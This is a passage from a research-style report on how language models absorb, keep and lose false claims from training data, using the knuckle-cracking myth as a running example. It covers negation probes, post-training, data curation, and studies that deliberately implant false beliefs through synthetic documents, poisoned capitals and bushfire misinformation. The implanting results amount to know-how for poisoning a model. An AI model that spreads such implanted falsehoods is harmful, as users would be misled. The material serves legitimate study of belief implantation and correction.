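|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | – | 4.54 |

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, fixed most or all of the problem in OLMo 2 and Apertus. The other two base models in the table already handled the denials correctly. Two Gemma models also improved, but their base versions gave the words "True" and "False" so little probability that their scores are hard to interpret.

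Laubrock also trained a probe on simple statements without "not" and applied it to the negated ones. In both base models, it classified them the wrong way round, with a *d′* of −1.28 and −1.43. After fine-tuning, the same kind of probe got them the right way round. In the base models, the direction that separated true from false simple statements apparently reflected whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not". This may explain what went wrong, but Laubrock didn't check whether the base models' answers followed this direction statement by statement.

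If they did, a base model's verdict on a rebuttal could be misleading. Take "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" and "Cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis", and suppose that the model judges both by whether knuckle cracking and arthritis belong together:

| What the model has stored | If it ignores "not" | If it reads "not" correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The myth | Accepts both sentences | Accepts the myth, rejects the denial |
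| The correction | Rejects both sentences | Rejects the myth, accepts the denial |

A model might accept a denial because it has stored the myth. Researchers can detect this by asking the model about both the myth and its denial. Fixing how the model reads "not" would also make a stored myth easier to detect, because the model would start to reject the correction. This reasoning extrapolates from cities to a disputed health claim, and it covers denials in the prompt, not what a model learns from denials during pretraining.

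To find where the repair takes place, Laubrock copied internal activity from the fine-tuned models into the base models. In OLMo 2, copying the activity at the words of the statement itself, at layer 12 of 32, carried over 82% of the improvement. Fine-tuning had changed how this model represents a negated statement. In Apertus, the same method carried over at most 23% of the improvement, compared with 96% when the activity was copied at the words after the statement, at layer 10. Fine-tuning had mainly changed how Apertus used the statement to reach an answer.

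### What post-training changes

These results fit the view that post-training mostly changes which stored information a model uses. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe pretraining as teaching a model to simulate many characters, and post-training as drawing out and refining one of them, the assistant. For the knuckle myth, post-training could make the assistant answer more like a careful writer without having to delete what the model learned from careless commenters. Evans and colleagues report that, at the same level of general ability, base models score well below chat models on *TruthfulQA*, which supports this view.

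Post-training can't bring out a correction that the model never stored. Laubrock also tested statements without "not" about miscellaneous facts, where success depends mainly on knowing the fact. OLMo 2's *d′* rose only from 1.79 in the base model to 1.84 in the final one. A probe on the base model reached only 2.15, so there was little unused knowledge for post-training to bring out.

Post-training can also make a judgment worse. When Laubrock asked six families of models whether a German text came from a person or an AI, post-training lowered *d′*, a measure of how well they told the two apart, by 0.34 on average, although probes could still recover the answer from the models' internal activity. The fine-tuning examples probably explain the drop. Those for OLMo 2 included 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false, but a search found none to judge who had written a text. This is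 only a correlation, and the search used set phrases, so it could have missed requests worded differently.

Laubrock therefore added 1,994 correctly labelled news articles to a smaller version of OLMo 2's fine-tuning data. This raised the model's *d′* for recognizing AI-written newspaper articles from −0.06 to 2.18, but lowered it from 0.04 to −0.58 on short chat messages. The model had learned features that indicate AI text in news but human text in chats. Fine-tuning on corrections of myths carries a similar risk if the myths share a feature other than being false. For instance, a model that learned to deny any warning about a harmless-looking habit would be right about knuckle cracking but wrong about sunbathing.

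A model can still produce the myth after successful post-training. An assistant may correctly tell a user that knuckle cracking doesn't cause arthritis, but if the user then asks for a realistic forum post by a worried grandmother, the most fitting text may contain the myth. According to the persona account, the assistant still needs to predict what such a person would write, and it would do this badly if training had removed the myth.

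## How far a learned falsehood spreads and how far correction removes it

A model that gives a false answer to one question may have learned only a phrase, or it may have learned something that also changes its advice, calculations and replies to critics. Slocum and colleagues measure this belief depth by testing whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it maintains the claim under scrutiny and argument, and whether its internal activity for the claim resembles its activity for genuine knowledge.

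### Training a model on a false world

Their main method is synthetic document fine-tuning. For each false claim, the researchers start with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then writes news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents set in that world, and revises them to support the claim more clearly. As described earlier, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents per claim, mixed with as many web pages. They did this for 24 claims of four kinds:

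| Kind of claim | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious, contradicting basic knowledge | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle, a technical falsehood that sounds plausible | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| False event from before the model's training data ended | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights protections in 2022 |
| False event from after that date | 5 | The US dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

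The original model already leaned towards many of the false recent events, because the researchers had chosen surprising real events. High scores for that group are therefore weaker evidence that the training worked.

The more plausible claims affected answers well beyond those to direct questions about them. For example, one model was trained on documents claiming that traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When asked whether a finance degree should include more psychology, it said yes and cited an invented researcher from those documents. Training on a false law of gravity even affected a model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The models also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the synthetic documents were in English.

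Some of this spread is a side effect of training so heavily on one subject. In early versions of the method, a model trained on false trial results for Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, brought up the drug when a user asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. Adding web pages to the training data, and starting each synthetic document with a tag that the model didn't have to predict, made this less common but didn't eliminate it. Ordinary pretraining on a few threads about knuckles would be much less likely to make a model keep returning to the subject.

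### What survives an argument

Most of the trained models also kept their false beliefs when challenged. The researchers told the model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false and that it should answer from common sense, but this barely changed the results. The model trained on the Kansas claim still replied that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, "according to verified information". When a second model argued against the false claims over four turns and pointed out contradictions, the trained models often tried to persuade it instead, using details from their synthetic documents.

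Longer reasoning didn't help much either. The researchers repeated part of the test with Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason in writing before it answers, and let it use up to about 1,200 tokens. It switched sides while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In a baking example, it wrote that 350°F is the common advice but still chose the false 450°F.

Models used egregious claims less than other false claims in practical tasks, and often identified them as false when asked to criticize a text. When the researchers showed a model full descriptions of the true and the false world and asked which was more likely, it mostly rejected the egregious version.

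Probes gave similar results. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements mostly classified the implanted claims, except the most egregious, as true and the facts they replaced as false. The researchers then trained a stricter probe to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. It detected most of them, but missed all five false events from after the training cutoff and three of the five from before it. Detecting a falsehood this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieved it, because the synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" unusually often, and the probe seems to have relied partly on how normal or unusual a claim sounded.

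### Documents, variety and plausibility

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents containing a false claim. Models usually began to favour the claim somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens. For egregious claims, adding more documents continued to help. These numbers are far higher than the 250 documents, described earlier, that were enough to teach models a response to an otherwise meaningless phrase, but here the training had to overcome what the model already knew.

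The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of different instructions used to generate them. At the low end, every document paraphrased a single description. Variety made little difference to answers to direct questions, but models trained on varied documents used the claim much more in related tasks. The many wordings of the knuckle myth provide some of this variety, though much less than a set of papers, news reports and manuals written to explore its consequences.

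The best predictor of success was the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer in a two-way choice. It explained roughly 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. The model's rating of how plausible a claim was predicted the outcome less well. This suggests that belief in a real myth should be easier to deepen than belief in most invented claims, because a pretrained model has probably seen the myth many times. This is an inference, since none of the 24 claims was a popular myth with a long history of rebuttals.

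Labelling the documents as false had surprisingly little effect. In one test, each document opened with a warning that someone had added it to the training data to make models believe something false. In another, the warning also identified the false parts. Both reduced belief in egregious claims but hardly affected belief in the others, even though the original model easily recognized the warnings when asked whether it could trust the documents. These warnings resemble a bare denial placed above a long article that supports a myth. By contrast, in a thread where several people give reasons against a one-line myth, most of the text is rebuttal.

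A different instruction prevented the false belief. The researchers trained a model on conversations whose prompt described the claim as false and told the model to pretend it was true. When the prompt was removed, the model no longer stated the claim as fact. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but didn't change its ordinary answers. If so, a model that attributes the knuckle myth to a certain kind of commenter might learn to imitate that commenter without adopting the myth as an assistant. Nobody has tested this with comment threads.

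### From a false answer to a decision

Those experiments used language models to judge whether an answer reflected the false claim. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu instead tested decisions with a fixed rule, so only the trained model's answers could change the outcome. They continued training eight models, with 500 million to 48 billion parameters, on 1,000 false statements per country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Matching models received 1,000 true statements in the same positions.

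The decisions came from a game called Guess the Capital. A board holds eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The trained model doesn't see the board. It answers seven questions, each asking whether a country's capital is among four named cities, and a program picks the city that fits the answers best. A constructed board for France could look like this:

| Cities named in the question | Answer if Paris | Answer if Berlin | A mixed set of answers |
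|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, Madrid, Vienna, Oslo | Yes | No | No |
| Berlin, Madrid, Lisbon, Oslo | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris, Berlin, Vienna, Lisbon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rome, Vienna, Lisbon, Oslo | No | No | No |
| Paris, Madrid, Rome, Lisbon | Yes | No | Yes |
| Berlin, Madrid, Rome, Vienna | No | Yes | No |
| Paris, Berlin, Rome, Oslo | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The eighth city, Athens, appears in no question, so seven answers of "no" would select it. Any two cities differ on exactly four questions. If the model answers one of the four that separate Paris from Berlin as though Berlin were the capital, the program still picks Paris, but if it answers three of them that way, the program picks Berlin.

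The mixed answers match Berlin on the first two questions and Paris on the others where the two cities differ. They differ from the answers for Paris, Berlin and Lisbon by two each. The program breaks such ties by how strongly the model favoured each answer, so it could pick Lisbon, even though nothing in the training text connected Lisbon with France.

Tian and Rizoiu also tested each fact directly, by checking whether the model gave the false capital a higher probability per token than the true one. The eight models did so in 95.8 to 100% of comparisons. In the game, however, false training raised the share of false choices by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The table shows four of the models.

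| Model | Direct preference for the false capital | False card chosen, after true / false training | True card chosen, after true / false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% / 21.3% | 56.5% / 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% / 2.8% | 95.8% / 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% / 13.4% | 88.1% / 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% / 2.7% | 99.4% / 96.1% |

The program's tolerance for a wrong answer explains only part of the gap. When the smallest model had to choose directly among all eight cities, it still picked the false capital 94.5% of the time. But on a single question that separated the true capital from the false one, it favoured the false side on only 42.4% of boards, compared with 27 to 29% after training on the true capital. Most of the effect disappeared once the question took the form of a list.

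The direct test also makes the false belief look firmer than it was, because it records only which answer scores higher and so counts a small lead for the falsehood the same as a large one. For the two smallest models, the training text kept 465 true statements about each country alongside the 1,000 false ones, so 68% were false. In a related set of runs with the same mixture, these models' average preference for the false capital was 61% and 57%. The preference is calculated from probabilities per token, so it isn't exactly the chance that the model would write the false answer.

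A correct direct answer can be equally misleading. In a version with 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. But the true capital's average lead in those cases had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 in log-probability per token. Those cases also accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the model had switched from the correct choice to the false one. A model might likewise reject the knuckle myth when asked about it and still be close to accepting it.

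Training on the falsehood also caused errors that had no obvious link to it. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but it chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often. The rest of the drop came from choosing other cities. Some of these errors could come from mixed answers, as in the constructed example, but a separate test suggests that Gemma had also become worse at this kind of question in general.

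A falsehood can be more likely to spread to related answers when the model states it first. Tian and Rizoiu asked three models questions about a country's capital, such as which currency people use there. When the models had to name the capital before answering, they gave the answer for the false city on 63 of 231 questions. When they had to answer immediately, they did so on one. Asked about the currency in Chile's capital, one model gave the Chilean peso when it answered immediately, but named Berlin and then the euro when it had to name the capital first. Answering with the peso doesn't prove that the model had rejected the falsehood, because it could have recalled Chile's currency without using the capital.

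Broad tests can miss a learned falsehood. After training on a false location for the spleen, a model gave the false answer to all 12 targeted questions, but it still correctly answered both questions about the spleen's location in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

### The arson story

Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on a real piece of misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts falsely claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action, including cautions, and 24 of them were charged over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose.

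The researchers continued training a Qwen model on ordinary text with 100 misleading passages mixed in, which made up 1.76% of the tokens. Other copies of the model received corrected versions of these passages or neutral text instead. They then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, using prompts that didn't mention the false claim.

| Training text | Answers that asserted arson arrests |
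|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

Ten of the 12 prompts didn't mention arson, and they produced 13 of the 15 false assertions. The three training runs ranged from two to eight false assertions out of 12. With that much variation and only one story, the exact rate means little, but in every run the misleading posts had more effect than either alternative.

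Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183. Others said that police had arrested 13 or 133 people for arson. To test the count and the wording separately, the researchers wrote new passages that combined either the correct count, 24, or the inflated count, 183, with either "arrests for arson" or the accurate wording about charges. The arrest wording produced false assertions in 58.3% of answers with the correct count and 66.7% with the inflated one. The accurate wording produced none with either count. This model's false assertions therefore depended on how the passages described the event and hardly at all on the count.

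Comments about knuckle cracking could have a similar effect. A model might lose details such as whose grandfather had the trouble or that it began at fifty, but keep the claim that cracking knuckles ruins the hands. A check for the original wording or a particular detail would miss the remaining claim.

Models trained on the corrected posts rarely mentioned arson arrests, but 18 of their 36 answers gave a wrong number of charges, about as many as for models trained on the misleading posts. A common wrong answer was that police had charged 14 people. A correction can teach a model what kind of event took place without teaching it the details.

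### Training on the truth afterwards

Further training on other subjects did not remove the false capitals. After 2,048 more training steps on geography statements that left out the affected countries, models began their answers with the false city on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. Llama and Gemma models also kept nearly all their false capitals after training on fresh background text.

Training on the true statements restored the facts, but its effect on decisions depended on whether the false statements had appeared beside true ones or replaced them in earlier training. Separate studies tested these two conditions, both using Qwen2.5-1.5B.

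| | False beside true | False instead of true |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for the true capital after correction | 98.8% | 96.4 to 100% |
| True card chosen before correction | 88.8% | 81.1 to 93.5% |
| True card chosen after correction | 82.7% | 10.8% |

After correction, models in the second study did no better than chance, which is 12.5% with eight cards. Models that had never trained on the falsehoods but received the same correction chose the true card 88.4% of the time. Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restores the factual answer but not the decisions that depend on it.

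The models played well before the correction and lost the ability during it. This isn't evidence that the old falsehood still controlled their decisions, because they picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards afterwards. They answered "true" about half of the time whether or not that was right, and they failed even on questions where the true and the false capital were in the same list. Replacing one set of facts with another and then reversing the change seems to have damaged the models' ability to use those facts in this format. The result comes from three runs of one small model. Corrected Llama and Gemma models also lost the ability to make such decisions, but so did copies that had never trained on the falsehoods.

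Comment threads are more like the study that kept the true statements, where the models mostly continued to play the game well. But their belief in the truth was weaker than before. After correction, the true capital's log-probability was typically about 5 higher than the false one's, compared with 13 to 17 higher in models that had received only true statements. When told to use the false capital in the game, the corrected models did so on 125 of 165 boards, while the others did so on 72. A model that has been corrected on a myth might likewise return to it more easily, when a user assumes it, than a model that never learned it. The comparison is uncertain because some of the models trained only on true statements also became worse at the game, and the two studies differed in more than whether they kept the true statements.

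When correction worked on a fact, it lasted. After training on the true capitals and then on another 512,000 tokens that didn't mention the countries, Llama and Gemma models each answered 48 test questions without giving a false capital.

### Falsehoods that exist only in the prompt

A falsehood in the prompt can affect how a model handles related tasks, even without training. Slocum and colleagues had another model write 20 persuasive prompts for each false claim and used the most effective one. The prompted model applied the claim in practical tasks and indirect reasoning, much as the fine-tuned models did. But it often dropped the claim when told to examine its beliefs or when another model argued against the claim, whereas the fine-tuned models seldom dropped it.

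Sutradhar and Roger found that training can narrow this difference. They trained a model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact given in the prompt. When they then put a new fact in the prompt, the model used it in causal questions and rough estimates nearly as often as a model trained on 10,000 documents about that fact alone. However, it kept asserting the fact less often when challenged. In one test, a user first said that the claim contradicted reliable sources, and then that authoritative references stated the opposite. In a larger model with 27 billion parameters, most of the apparent belief came from answers that openly relied on the prompt. The model stated a new fact without naming the prompt as its source in at most 20% of answers.

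Models trained on one false fact also lost much of their ability to tell real things from fictional ones, a problem that the prompt-based method mostly avoided. Sutradhar and Roger tested this by asking models whether various things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as a substance called "orrenite". The trained models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, however, hardly changed.

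Text in the prompt can also override a falsehood in the weights, at least temporarily. When Slocum and colleagues put a detailed true account in the results of a simulated web search, the fine-tuned models lost much of their false belief. But false search results shifted the original model toward the falsehood by a similar amount, so the improvement reflects a tendency to follow search results more than an ability to recognize the truth. In the bushfire study, giving the models the correct legal categories removed the claim about arson arrests from all 12 answers. A model that has learned the knuckle myth may therefore answer correctly if a search tool fetches the comment about the 2011 study, then repeat the myth in the next conversation.

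### Mixed text, early in training

In all these experiments, the model had finished pretraining before it encountered the falsehood. This matters most for the finding that implausible claims are fragile. An inverse cube law of gravity conflicts with physics that the model has already learned, but a model early in pretraining hasn't learned that physics yet. The early model might accept the claim as readily as any other and revise it later, or it might store later facts in a way that fits the error. Fine-tuning a finished model can't show which happens.

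The falsehoods in these experiments were also much more concentrated than a myth would be in pretraining data. Half of the documents in Slocum and colleagues' training text supported a single false claim, and false statements made up about 35% of the tokens in the main capital experiment with small Qwen models. The bushfire passages were sparser, but the whole training run was only 256,000 tokens. In pretraining, comments about knuckles are spread among trillions of tokens on other subjects, so the model has more time to forget each one and more related knowledge to compare it with.

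The synthetic documents also agreed with each other, and belief depended heavily on that consistency, as described earlier. Threads that contain rebuttals are inconsistent, so models should learn the myth less deeply from them than these experiments suggest. The capital experiment that kept the true statements more closely resembles such threads, but its true and false sentences were separate documents, and none was a reply to another.

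The trained models also may not have believed the claims consistently across contexts. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that the tests for an implanted belief are essentially the same as those for any other belief and share their weaknesses. A model that passes them could still be playing a role. How much its answer varies with context probably depends more on the content of the claim than on how the model learned it.

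*Layer of Truth* (2025) describes a design closer to a disputed subject. It continues pretraining a model on true and false versions of the same statements, with the false share set at levels such as 10%, 50%, 90% and 100%, and tracks which version the model prefers during training. This can show how belief changes with the balance of claims. But the training text consists only of these statements, and the model has already been pretrained, so the design leaves out the surrounding web text and the early stage at which a model would first encounter a real thread.

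## How data curation changes what is learned from disputed text

Developers who want to keep a model from learning the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis can change the text before training starts. They can remove documents about the dispute, keep only documents that score well for quality, repeat the best ones, rewrite them, or add labels. Most large training sets already go through several of these steps, though rarely because of myths. Developers usually judge the results by general tests of knowledge and reasoning, so the effects on disputed claims must mostly be inferred from how each step works.

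### Scoring documents for quality

A quality classifier is a small model that scores documents to help developers decide which to keep. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes the usual method, in which developers choose a reference collection they consider good and train the classifier to recognize similar text. Common choices are Wikipedia, books and journal articles. The survey adds that "high-quality" is not a well-defined term for pretraining data.

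Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a recent classifier in detail in *Olmo 3*. Olmo 3 is the Allen Institute for AI's family of open models. Web pages make up 76% of its 5.9-trillion-token pretraining mix. The team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Simple rules removed unsuitable pages, such as those that were too short, too repetitive or not in English. This left 38.7 billion documents, which deduplication reduced to 9.7 billion.

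To score these texts, the team trained a classifier to distinguish positive examples from ordinary web text. Some of the positive examples came from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The others were conversations with AI chatbots, many written entirely by AI models. The classifier is simple and fast, and scores a text based on its words and short word sequences.

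Nothing in this training marks an answer as true or false. Here are two constructed explanations:

- "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis because each pop grinds away a little of the cartilage."
- "Cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis because each pop is only gas moving in the joint fluid."

Both give a claim and a mechanism in plain language, and they share much of their wording. The classifier would probably score them about the same, and well above "No, it doesn't". Clear writers may be right more often than unclear ones, so the score may indirectly favour accuracy, but the training doesn't ensure this.

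The classifier also gives each document a single score. Olmo 3's pretraining mix has no separate Reddit collection, so a forum thread would normally enter the mix as a web page with many comments. The constructed thread would therefore be kept or removed as a whole. If its comments were separate documents, none would reach the classifier, because an earlier rule removes documents with fewer than five sentences.

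Such scores can have little to do with accuracy, as a test of an older filter showed. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the classifier that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, which was trained to tell books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. They scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual reliability and 7,700 from outlets rated low, and found no significant difference between the two groups (*p* = 0.085). With so many articles, this *p*-value means that the shares of articles from the two groups that passed any given cut-off would differ by at most about two percentage points. The ratings apply to outlets rather than to single articles, so the test could have missed a preference for accurate articles within an outlet.

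The filter did respond to style. Among 10,000 opinion pieces from American school newspapers, doubling an article's length raised its score by about 9 percentage points, and using words such as "I" or "you" lowered it by about 5. In the constructed thread, the opening post would lose points for the "you" in "you will regret it", and all seven comments would lose points for being short.

Newer classifiers are often trained on a language model's ratings instead of a reference collection. For FineWeb-Edu, a widely used set of web pages, a large model rated sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a small classifier was trained to predict those ratings. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested this classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia by having a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia.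 The model was told to keep the information and change only the presentation. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on the FineWeb-Edu classifier and from just under 1.2 to about 1.6 on the other two. With a pass mark of 3, between 5 and 7% of the rewritten pages passed although their originals had scored 2 or less.

The ratings that the classifiers imitate seem to be part of the problem. When students rated 100 pages by the same criteria, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. The researchers had chosen pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for typical pages.

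This experiment tested style rather than truth, and the rewriting model may have accidentally changed some of the content. Still, it suggests that such a filter could accept a health site that states the knuckle myth in encyclopedic prose and reject a thread that correctly rebuts it. The three classifiers also process at most 512 tokens at a time. Unless developers split long pages, a thread's score would depend only on the opening post and the first replies, and a careful rebuttal further down would not affect it.

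### Repeating the best pages

Ettinger and colleagues used their scores for more than filtering. They sorted the web pages into 24 topics, such as health, and divided each topic into 20 equal tiers by score. They discarded the lowest 40% of each topic and included the best pages several times. The number of copies followed a curve:

copies(*x*) = *C* (*x* − 0.4)^*p* e^(λ(*x* − 0.4)) for *x* ≥ 0.4, and 0 below that

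Here *x* is a page's rank within its topic, from 0 for the worst score to 1 for the best. For each topic, the team looked for values of *C*, *p* and λ for which the area under the curve gave the amount of text they wanted and pages in the top tier averaged no more than seven copies each.

The team had earlier removed most of the repetition that came from the web itself, even though previous research had found that pages with many copies tend to be slightly better. Pasting the knuckle myth onto a thousand sites therefore adds little to the training data, but a single page that explains the myth well can appear there seven times.

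Deduplication could also help corrections, because the team kept the most recently collected of any near-identical pages, and a later copy of a thread has had more time to attract replies. But this applied only to pages that were about 80% alike. The first three comments of the constructed thread all support the myth and make up less than half of its text. If Common Crawl had saved the page after those three comments and again later, the dataset would probably keep both versions, including the one without any rebuttal.

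A simplified curve shows how much the scores can matter. Suppose the lowest-scoring 40% of pages get no copies, the next 55% get one each, and the top 5% get seven each. The top 5% then supplies 0.35 / 0.90, or 39%, of the topic's training text. Suppose also, with invented figures, that 100 health pages of equal length assert the myth and 50 deny it.

| | Pages in the lowest 40% | Pages in the next 55% | Pages in the top 5% | Copies in the training text |
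|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Critics write more clearly** | | | | |
| Myth | 60 | 38 | 2 | 52 |
| Denial | 10 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| **Believers write more clearly** | | | | |
| Myth | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Denial | 30 | 18 | 2 | 32 |

In both cases, 67% of the pages support the myth before curation. Afterwards, the myth's share of the training text is 34% if the critics write more clearly and 76% if the believers do. A model that matched these frequencies would reject the myth in the first case and repeat it in the second, although the number of people arguing for each side was the same in both.

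This probably overstates the effect of repetition. The experiments with invented biographies showed that models learn a fact less well from identical copies than from different wordings. Ettinger and colleagues likewise cite evidence that repeating a document more than a few times brings rapidly diminishing returns.

The team tested the method on models with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. On questions and answers, prediction error was 1.000 bits per byte when the team repeated pages according to their score, and 1.031 to 1.065 when it kept only the top 5 to 50% of pages. The improvement was larger for mathematics and code. These results give developers good reason to use the method, but they don't show how it affects what a model learns about a claim that well-written pages get wrong.

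### Turning threads into flashcards

After pretraining, Olmo 3 went through a shorter training stage on 100 billion tokens of selected text. A dataset called Reddit To Flashcards supplied 5.9% of those tokens. To make the dataset, the team chose Reddit forums on academic subjects and paired posts with comments on them. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then rewrote each pair as multiple-choice questions and answers, using seven formats for variety.

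The 5.9 billion tokens contain 101 million items, an average of about 58 tokens each. That is enough for a question, a few short options and an answer, but not for a dispute. The table shows what the method could produce from the constructed thread if that thread came from one of the chosen forums.

| Opening post paired with | Possible question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| The grandfather anecdote | What can years of knuckle cracking lead to? | Damaged hands |
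| The bare denial | Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis? | No |
| The comment about gas bubbles | What makes the sound when a knuckle cracks? | Gas bubbles in the joint fluid |
| The comment about the study | What did a 2011 study find about people who crack their knuckles? | They had no more arthritis in their hands than others |

Turning the thread into flashcards strengthens the bare denial most. In the thread, the denial makes sense only with the post above it, but the flashcard includes the subject and answers the question that a user is likely to ask. The change also strengthens the anecdote by presenting one man's story as a general fact. Each flashcard gives a single answer, which may be right or wrong, and omits the disagreement.

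GPT-4o-mini might use its stored knowledge to correct the myth as it writes. A model trained on its text would then learn GPT-4o-mini's version of the claim instead of the commenter's. This is probably an improvement for famous myths, but less reliably so for claims that few people have discussed.

*Olmo 3* describes this dataset without mentioning any check that the answers are true. The prompts, which the team publishes separately, may ask for accurate answers, but that wouldn't verify them. For other material in the same stage, the team's filters included checks of verifiable claims in reasoning examples, and the team removed Python code with syntax errors. Software can detect a syntax error far more easily than a false claim that a habit causes arthritis.

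The team trained one model on 5 billion tokens of flashcards and 5 billion of web text, and another on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. The model trained with flashcards scored 3 points higher on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and more than 2 points higher on a group of multiple-choice tests outside science and mathematics.

Some of this gain may come from practice with multiple-choice questions, which the dataset was partly meant to provide. The team warns that text formatted like test tasks tends to have an outsized effect on evaluation results. Even so, flashcards with mostly wrong answers would be unlikely to raise an MMLU score, so the result is mild evidence that most of the answers are right, though it can't show whether the wrong ones include popular myths.

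Rewriting doesn't always help, even by these measures. The team also tested several sets of web text that Nvidia had rewritten with language models. One set, made up of varied questions and answers, improved the scores. Four others, including one of condensed pages and one of knowledge extracted from pages, did worse than natural text.

### Removing a subject or a kind of page

The most thorough way to keep a myth out of a model is to remove every document that discusses it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of removal in *Deep Ignorance*, on knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, taking out any document containing at least two terms from a list of technical words.

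The filtered models had little knowledge of the target subject, and the researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted relearning it during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the subject, more than ten times as much training as models could withstand when their developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining.

A similar filter for the myth might remove documents that contain both "knuckle" and "arthritis". If the constructed thread were one document, the filter would remove all of it. If each comment were a separate document, it would remove the opening post and the comment about the 2011 study. It would keep the comment about the grandfather's ruined hands, both comments that agree with the myth and the weak argument about gas bubbles. Comments with the best evidence against a myth usually name the myth, so a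 word filter is likely to remove them.

Removing both sides also leaves the model without a correction. If a user asks about knuckles, the model has to answer from what it knows about joints in general. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the removed information when it was in the prompt. If a search tool fetched a post asserting the knuckle myth, a model that never saw the dispute might accept it more readily than one that had learned the rebuttals. The study didn't test this, because it measured knowledge of a subject, not belief in disputed claims.

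Developers could instead remove comment threads as a category, and quality filters already change how many of them end up in training data. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of web text by topic and format, then compared the result with what two popular filters, the FineWeb-Edu classifier and DCLM-fasttext, select from it. DCLM-fasttext was trained on AI conversations and the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, as Olmo 3's classifier later was.

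| Format | Share before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |

One filter cuts the share of comment threads almost in half, and the other increases it by half. Both increase the share of encyclopedia-style articles and academic writing, where the myth is presumably less common. Either filter might therefore improve the overall balance between myth and correction, even if it doesn't identify which commenter is right.

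Wettig and colleagues then trained models with about 1.4 billion parameters on the filtered text. The average score on nine standard tests was 51.6% without a quality filter, 54.2% with FineWeb-Edu and 55.1% with DCLM-fasttext. To find out where the gains came from, they copied each filter's mix of topics and formats but chose the pages within each group at random. This reproduced 84% of the gain from FineWeb-Edu and 35% of the gain from DCLM-fasttext. FineWeb-Edu therefore helps mostly by favouring certain topics and formats, and much less by choosing between pages of the same kind, such as two threads about knuckles.

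The best share of comment threads also depended on the test. The researchers predicted that the best mix for MMLU would take 8.7% of its text from comment sections, slightly more than the share in the unfiltered web, and that the best mix for HellaSwag, which tests everyday situations, would take 4.8%. Both are general tests, and the researchers point out that their categories don't capture factual errors, so the results give no direct reason to expect a model trained on fewer threads to have fewer false beliefs.

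### Keeping bad text and adding context

One argument for keeping some bad text is that a model can't learn to recognize what it has never seen. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) tested this with toxic language. Models trained on more of it became better at identifying toxicity, and their internal representation of toxicity overlapped less with other features. They produced more toxic text at first, but methods for reducing toxicity worked better on them. According to the paper, too much toxic text may reverse this advantage.

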